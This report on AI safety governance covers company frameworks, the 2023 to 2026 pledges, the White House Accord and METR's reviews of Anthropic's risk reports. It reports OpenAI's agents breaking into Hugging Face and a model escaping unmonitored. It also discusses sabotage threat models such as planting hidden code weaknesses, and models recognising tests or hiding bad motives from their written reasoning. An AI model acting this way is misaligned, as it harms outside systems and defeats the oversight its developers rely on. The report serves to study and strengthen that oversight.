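These tests measure the speed of research, not who gains power from it. A model that transformed robotics or weapons development without speeding up AI research would not meet them. The safeguards Anthropic attaches to the threshold are meant to stop thieves, malicious employees and misaligned models from causing a catastrophe. A company that kept its models secure, obeyed the law and still gained an overwhelming economic lead could satisfy all of them.

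Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, which could cover an extreme concentration of power. But its Responsible Scaling Policy does not explain how staff would recognise such a concentration, and it refers to "rapid" disruption, which excludes a shift that takes fifteen years. Anthropic handles other harms through its Usage Policy and its research on societal effects, but neither gives it a rule for deciding when to delay its next model.

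Google recognises a related danger in a single passage on security, warning that the theft of a model able to speed up AI research could have lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it. Google treats this as a reason to protect the model's weights, but a rapid release by Google could also leave society too little time to adapt.

### Keeping people in charge

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a set of rules for how its models behave that ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if the only way to finish it is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans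 for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The rule about accepting failure is useful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task, and a model that reliably followed the rule would have stopped. But the code concerns a person's control over a model, and people can lose influence over an institution even when all its models are obedient. If a bank uses obedient models to decide all its loans, its managers remain in control, but its customers may have no human to appeal to. Obedient models also make it easier for whoever has authority over them to do without staff who might refuse an order.

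In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies publicly disagreed about how much authority people should ever give to AI. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI head, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

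Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction works well for a car but less well for public administration, where governing consists largely of tasks. An official who lets AI assess one disability claim has delegated a task. But if AI assesses every claim, drafts the rules for assessing them and hears the appeals, it is doing much of the governing, although nobody decided that it should. None of the executives' companies has a framework that specifies when delegating tasks becomes delegating governing.

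### Harm that crosses no threshold

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues focused on this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Besides the dependence of states and employers on human labour, they considered culture, which people have so far produced for one another and which AI could increasingly produce and select. They argued that losses of influence in these areas would reinforce each other. The owners of an automated economy could spend their wealth on shaping laws and public opinion, which could then favour more automation. Competition would make this cycle hard to stop, because a company or country that kept people in their roles might fall behind those that did not.

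A hypothetical example shows why an if-then commitment would miss slow, diffuse harm. Over ten years, a country's banks, courts and welfare offices replace most of their caseworkers with AI. Every model passes its tests for weapons and cyberattacks, can be switched off, and makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced. By the tenth year, hardly anyone remembers how to do the work themselves, so no minister dares to switch the systems off. The companies that run them pay a large share of the country's taxes and advise on the rules that apply to them.

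No single release caused this harm, and holding one back would have changed little. The danger grew even when the models did not improve, because it came from how many institutions used them and how hard it became to stop. To detect it, a developer would have to measure how much institutions depend on the models as well as what the models can do. Kulveit and colleagues therefore called for ways to measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state.

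Others would leave such effects mainly to governments and public institutions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to determine how fast it changes society. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

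There are good reasons to leave slow and diffuse harms to governments. An AI company cannot set unemployment benefits, guarantee a right of appeal to a human judge or reform the tax system, and most people would not want it to. If a company withheld a model because it disapproved of the likely effects on employment, it would be making economic policy for millions of people who never elected it. Slow change would also give legislators time to see and correct problems.

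Kulveit and colleagues would reply that institutions have to remain willing to act for people who are no longer economically necessary. Reform is easiest while workers and voters still have leverage, but the need for it may become obvious only after they have lost some. The disagreement is partly about speed and partly about whether institutions can repair themselves while they are changing. Testing a model cannot settle either question, but the second gives governments a reason to start reforming early even if adoption is slow.

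Even if governments handle the response to job losses, developers still have a responsibility. They have detailed records of which tasks people hand over to AI, and officials planning for those losses would need that information. A framework could require developers to share it without giving them any say over economic policy.

### Research, rules for users and public-benefit funds

Companies' programmes for dealing with slow harms are separate from their process for approving a model. Since 2025, Anthropic has published its Economic Index, which uses records of conversations with Claude to track which kinds of work people give to AI. The Index can show, for example, a growing reliance on AI in accounting, but not whether accountants are losing their jobs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not set a level of automation in the Index at which the company would slow down.

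OpenAI studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being and sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that develops standards for recording where digital content came from. Google has published the materials for its manipulation studies so that other researchers can repeat them. These efforts help outsiders see or measure a problem. The companies' usage rules go further by prohibiting some harmful uses, but these rules restrict only customers.

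Funds address the distribution of wealth more directly. Mowshowitz recounts that Amodei, defending Anthropic's record in October 2026, cited its recent contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. Such a fund can pass on some of the gains from AI to people who own no shares in AI companies, but it does not give them a say in what Anthropic builds. As long as the fund keeps the stock, it also benefits when Anthropic grows faster, so it is unlikely to press the company to slow down.

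None of these programmes constrains a decision to train or release a model. Anthropic's risk reports could link the programmes to those decisions, because the company must explain in them whether the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified. Those are currently catastrophic risks, so Anthropic can count faster medical research or economic growth as benefits without having to count lost jobs or weakened institutions as harms. It could include these harms without setting a precise threshold, by reporting what its own research had found and explaining why it went ahead.

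## Pledges made to governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026

AI companies have made joint safety promises to governments three times: at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House on 29 September 2026. None of these pledges carries a penalty for breaking it. The 2023 promises were the broadest and covered some of the social harms that company frameworks leave out. The Seoul pledge made frameworks common across the industry. The 2026 pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is much shorter but is the only one in which companies agreed to have an outside auditor check their safety controls.

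| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 in July 2023, 16 by July 2024 | 16 at the summit, more later | 6 |
| Main promise | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | Publish a framework with risk thresholds and act on it | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Easiest promise to check | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | A framework by February 2025 | A board committee on safety |
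| Slow harm to society | Research on bias, privacy and other social risks | Not a focus | Not covered |
| Means of checking | None | Companies' own disclosures | An outside auditor or evaluator |

### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the companies promised to:

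1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous flaws, a practice called red-teaming
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
6. report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and risks
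7. give priority to research on risks to society
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI

The last two come closer to addressing long-term societal impact than anything in the later pledges, but they are among the vaguest. The seventh includes a promise of "empowering trust and safety teams", with no indication of how much power those teams should have. A company could also publish research on a social harm and release a model that worsens that harm without breaking its promise.

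The original scope was also narrow. In July 2023 the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could match its rivals' best models without the commitments applying. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than their own best.

The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect. The White House did not set up a system to monitor whether they did.

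### Did companies keep the 2023 promises?

Wang and colleagues tried to find out from public documents whether the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the text. A company scored a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and nothing otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

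OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and each scored at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Three indicators covered this area, so the companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points.

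The companies may be doing better than that result suggests. They have good reason not to describe their defences against thieves, and they had not promised to publish most of the information the researchers looked for. Some signatories also did little model development of their own, so a promise to protect unreleased weights barely applied to them. Wang and colleagues measured public evidence that a company had kept its promises, so a secretive company with excellent security would score badly.

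The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did, since OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models and published the results without it. Wang and colleagues suggested that future pledges have each company report after six months on what it has done to meet each commitment, which would take little effort. They also wanted pledges to specify what evidence would count as keeping them.

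### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul pledge, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was more specific about what companies had to produce. Each signatory promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each signatory also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

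The signatories came from several countries, including China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, and more signatories joined after the summit. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the results in late 2025, twelve signatories had published frameworks and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

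Companies that missed the deadline are easy to identify, which is an improvement on the 2023 pledges. It is harder to judge whether the twelve that published frameworks kept their promises, because the commitments called for thresholds of intolerable risk and the frameworks are vague about how much risk is tolerable.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment in each area, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

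Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low, but the standard was deliberately high because it came from industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

It may be fairer to judge companies against what others in the industry have already written. The researchers combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median was 20%. Companies can name a risk officer or arrange an internal audit without new scientific discoveries, so the immaturity of AI safety research is a poor excuse for this gap.

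SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it ranked, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. It disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. The ranking depends heavily on what the assessors count. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and other conduct, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

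Stelling and colleagues report that xAI promised in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports them. Wang and colleagues' method could in principle detect a failure like this, because they looked for evidence of what companies had done. But it would not detect a promise too weak to be worth keeping, which is what Stelling and colleagues looked for. OpenAI could therefore score 83% on Wang and colleagues' measure, because it had published evidence of keeping most of some fairly loose promises, and 33% on Stelling and colleagues' measure, because its framework still lacked much of what a safety engineer in aviation would expect.

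### The calls to slow down in 2026

None of these promises limited how fast companies could improve their models. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

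They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, since every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

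Dario Amodei went further on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached that point could greatly reduce the risk.

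Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
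- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Without such evaluators, no company could be sure its rivals were keeping to an agreed pace, so each would have a reason to cheat.

Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the endorsements differed in substance. Sam Altman agreed with the aim and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access, which was the only new commitment in the replies that outsiders could later check. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his own idea that competitors should test one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google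 DeepMind, linked the essay to his proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

Some members of Congress wanted duties backed by penalties. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for civil and criminal liability. Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, now and in the future. President Trump rejected any slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

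### The four layers of the White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies also undertake to ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways".
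2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. The first layer calls for monitoring during training, and the second gives an internal team the job of noticing gaps like this one. If managers overruled that team, the auditor could find the same gap, and both the team and the auditor would tell the directors on the committee.

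That last possibility matters because internal warnings may not be enough. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A direct line to the board gives such warnings another way to reach the directors, but it helps only if they are willing to act.

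The layers were partly familiar. OpenAI already had a board safety committee, and Anthropic's policy already provided for outside reviews of its procedures. The Accord's main contribution was to set out the same basic structure for six companies at once, including xAI, which had scored 16% for governance in Stelling and colleagues' assessment.

Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges.

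### What the Accord leaves open

The wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes is firm in tone, with companies "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. But several decisions that would determine how much the audits are worth remain with the companies:

- Each company can choose its own auditor. Business Standard notes that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing.
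- The auditor's task is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended". A weak filter that does everything its designers meant it to do could pass.
- The auditor reports to the board committee. The signatories did not promise to publish the findings, so a damning report could stay inside the company.
- A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding", and a legal consequence would have to come from elsewhere, for example if the Federal Trade Commission treated a broken public promise as deceptive.

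The Accord also sets no threshold at which a company would have to stop and no limit on pace. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but did not specify who would serve on it or how it would work.

Amodei called the pledge "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as a success and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Mark Zuckerberg thought it should give people more confidence in the technology each company was building. People would have better grounds for that confidence if they could read the audits.

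Outsiders know even less about another voluntary arrangement from the same year, a framework for federal review of frontier systems that resulted from an executive order of 2 June. The administration kept the framework's text confidential. In September, advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). There may be good security reasons to keep test results secret, but the case for keeping the rules of the review secret seems weaker.

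### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the clearest public steps on outside auditing, although both had promised them before the Accord. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. OpenAI made its agreement with METR and three other evaluators in November.

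Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of external evaluator at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds the employee-like access. A company could probably satisfy the Accord with an evaluator from any tier.

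Even the top tier of access has limits. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access but told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He pointed out that large banks, Anthropic's own comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, largely because both want to protect their intellectual property.

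There is less evidence of a slower pace. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This broke no promise, because the Accord has no rule on speed and Hassabis had supported a direction more than a timetable. Anthropic slowed down somewhat. On 30 November, Amodei said it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better.

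Anthropic has adopted a waiting period too. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a new model that advances the frontier cannot work on future models for its first 14 days, except on safety research. The wait gives staff time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

### Amodei's outline for legislation

Amodei wants Congress to make that wait 60 to 90 days for every frontier company, with a qualified agency able to extend it. The wait under Anthropic's own rule is less than a quarter of his proposed minimum. The gap is a good indication of how far even a willing company goes without a law that applies to its competitors. It is not necessarily hypocrisy, since waiting alone puts a company at a disadvantage.

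The waiting period is one of five parts in the outline that Amodei published on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the others:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators embedded in each company
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further

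The embedded evaluators and the testing resemble the Accord's third layer, except that the government can act on what the evaluators find. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules than Congress in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. These two conditions make it harder for AI companies to use a mild federal law to avoid stricter state rules or liability.

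Amodei still opposes a general pause. He believes AI can be built safely, expects great benefits from it, and does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would instead ban AI too powerful for humans to control. They disagree with Amodei about whether more time would be enough, since a waiting period would only postpone the problem unless researchers could learn to control stronger models.

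Mowshowitz supports much of the outline but doubts that its audits would be effective. A company that wanted only to look safe could write a risk assessment that met the legal requirements but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's law that is separate from the policy it treats as its real one. The outline would therefore need to specify who judges the assessments, a question the Accord leaves to the companies.

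### Self-regulation and regulatory capture

*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Amodei's argument in September that companies should set standards together while legislators work, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. Voluntary standards can also apply across borders, and Wang and colleagues add that they let companies try different methods without worrying mainly about legal risk. If a method fails, a company can replace it in weeks.

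Amodei also thinks competition can raise standards. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This pressure may well work for practices that researchers care about and can see. It gives less protection when outsiders can't see a practice, or when a company would lose more by adopting it than it would gain from a few good recruits.

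Critics of legislation worry about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules written around rich frontier companies would let those companies set the terms and shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei had thought a lot about how to control AI but not at all about how to control the officials who could switch it off. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the September essay an attempt to hold China back, partly through "regulatory monopolies".

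This argument has some merit, because a rule modelled on what Anthropic already does would cost Anthropic less than its rivals, and the company was preparing to sell shares when it proposed one. However, an earlier Anthropic proposal, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would have applied only to developers that used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small startup would therefore have been exempt. A newcomer would have to comply only once it could afford its own lawyers, though older companies would have helped to write the rules.

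The objection also applies to self-regulation, perhaps with more force. Under the Accord, six established companies together write the standards, choose their own auditors and decide what the public will see. Legislators at least hold hearings and answer to voters, and courts can review what an agency does. Le Pogam's concern about officials with too much power is a stronger reason to give companies a right of appeal and limit what an agency can block than to leave the same decisions to the companies. Amodei himself wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

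## Outside review of Anthropic's risk claims

Under every framework described so far, the company is the main judge of its own safety. Outside review is supposed to provide a second opinion, and Anthropic has worked with one reviewer, METR, long enough to show how useful that opinion is. METR has checked several of Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe, and in autumn 2026 it measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found mistakes, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the latest assessment before publication, so readers have to take much of it on trust.

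| What METR examined | Dates | METR's conclusion | What the public cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | The risk was low, as Anthropic argued | Some technical details, and Anthropic's answers to a checklist |
| Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Report dated 11 February 2026, review published 12 March | The risk was very low but not negligible, as Anthropic argued | Five passages of the report |
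| Automated research section of the February 2026 risk report | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | The risk was very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish it | The full survey and other internal records behind the section |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Progress was about twice as fast as before | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### The 2025 pilot

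The first review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine ways Claude Opus 4 might do this, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It argued that all nine were unlikely, mainly because the model was unreliable on long tasks, could not reliably hide what it had done on complex ones, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

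METR read Anthropic's complete sabotage risk report, a draft critique by a separate team inside Anthropic, and samples of the test data. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its answers, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that scores badly for writing suspicious reasoning may learn to leave it out while behaving the same way. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

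This can happen without anyone lying. Anthropic had assumed something about its own model and checked it after a question from outside. METR's comments led to other corrections too. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the final version lists 3 and 9. The main remaining disagreement was over whether Opus 4 could recognise a test, or keep a bad motive out of its written reasoning, without reasoning about it in words. If so, good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR still considered the risk low, partly because the model was not very capable.

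The pilot was much less able to detect dishonesty. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers and compare their accounts, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more training had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have been reliable if the developer had been trying to game the review.

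Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential information before publication, and it made no changes. METR found Anthropic's cuts to its own report small and justified, and persuaded Anthropic to summarise one of the removed passages.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR (2026) next reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text and written answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed with the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. Its main concern was again that the model might have behaved well because it could tell it was being tested. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR reviewed both versions.

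METR wrote that its confidence came partly from the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company cannot have this kind of evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

METR's review, published on 8 May, was more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, where the company argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. The model had done too well on most of the automated tests for them to settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

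METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey:

- The key question asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was one in a thousand.
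- The title and wording presented the survey as a way to rule the ability out, which may have nudged people towards low answers.
- Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same with employees whose answers implied less risk.
- Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question.

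METR also objected to the argument itself. If AI ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people still chose the direction of research, research would not be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected most of the reasoning behind it. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests of the model and months of public use supported the conclusion. Anthropic was expected to correct its account of the survey, and METR issued a second version of the review that took the correction into account.

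For this review, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. Anthropic did not use the veto or ask for any redactions, and METR said it hoped to do without such vetoes in future. Timing was a bigger problem in practice, because the review came out more than two months after the risk report, and by then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither document covered.

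### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, was 186 pages long and covered events up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". One was for misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The other, raised retroactively, was for known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests.

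Self-reporting worked here, but late. Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous one, and the company disclosed a failure that made its earlier report look worse, when it could have fixed the filters quietly. But Anthropic had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards only in May 2025, so the gap lasted for most of the time they had existed. The gap was also open when the company issued its February report, which therefore rated this risk too low.

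METR's review of the February report could not have caught this, because it did not cover the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Its later reviews of the August report covered only misalignment and automated research. METR says it lacks expertise in chemical and biological weapons, which is a good reason not to judge those sections, but an outsider who hears that METR reviewed a risk report could easily assume that someone had checked the filters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not done so when it came out, as *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out.

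Anthropic said in its August report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR later read both the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

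### How the automated research threshold works

That difference matters because Anthropic's automated research threshold is set at double speed. Besides models that could replace its entire research staff, the threshold covers "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines by four conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the usual rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities.
2. The rate must be double by two comparisons. One is with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The other is with the fastest pace it has actually sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
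3. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the cause is not mainly extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The words "or expect" make the threshold an early warning, because Anthropic can cross it based on unfinished models, before any existing model has doubled the pace.

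Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer normally uses three times as much computing power each year and gets three times as much out of each unit of it, for a ninefold gain. Yearly gains multiply rather than add, so a developer moving at double speed makes a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year. At *s* times the normal speed, the yearly gain is 9 to the power of *s*.

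If computing power still only triples, the contribution from better methods must rise from threefold to 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of improvement in one. This is one reason why doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as crossing the threshold. The policy specifically warns against confusing the two.

Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February 2026. In version 3.1, in April, it changed how it would judge whether a model had crossed it. It described the revision as mostly clarification but acknowledged some changes of substance. In version 3.4, in July, it addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in research. For example, progress might have fallen to half its old pace as easy discoveries ran out, but AI tools bring it back up. AI has then doubled the speed of research compared with what would have happened without it, but overall progress is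 no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the pace might stay where it was.

The narrower definition makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway AI development, but it also means that AI could do a large share of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall pace looked normal. Anthropic narrowed the definition about five weeks before its August report placed it below the threshold. The timing is bound to look convenient, but the new wording probably did not decide the result, because the report found less than a doubling even compared with research without AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

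### METR's estimate of the speed-up

From August to October 2026, METR staff had much deeper access to Anthropic than in the earlier reviews. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency, internal surveys, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and they conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, presents METR's own estimate, whereas the earlier reviews checked arguments that Anthropic had written.

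It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. In a narrower calculation using Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many tests, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

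The table puts these figures into the policy's example. It is only an illustration, because the index measures test scores while the example measures computing power and efficiency, and the two may not rise together.

| Speed compared with the baseline | Gain in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 9-fold |
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 27-fold |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | about 65-fold |
| 2 (the threshold) | 81-fold |
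| 2.8 (high end of METR's interval) | about 470-fold |

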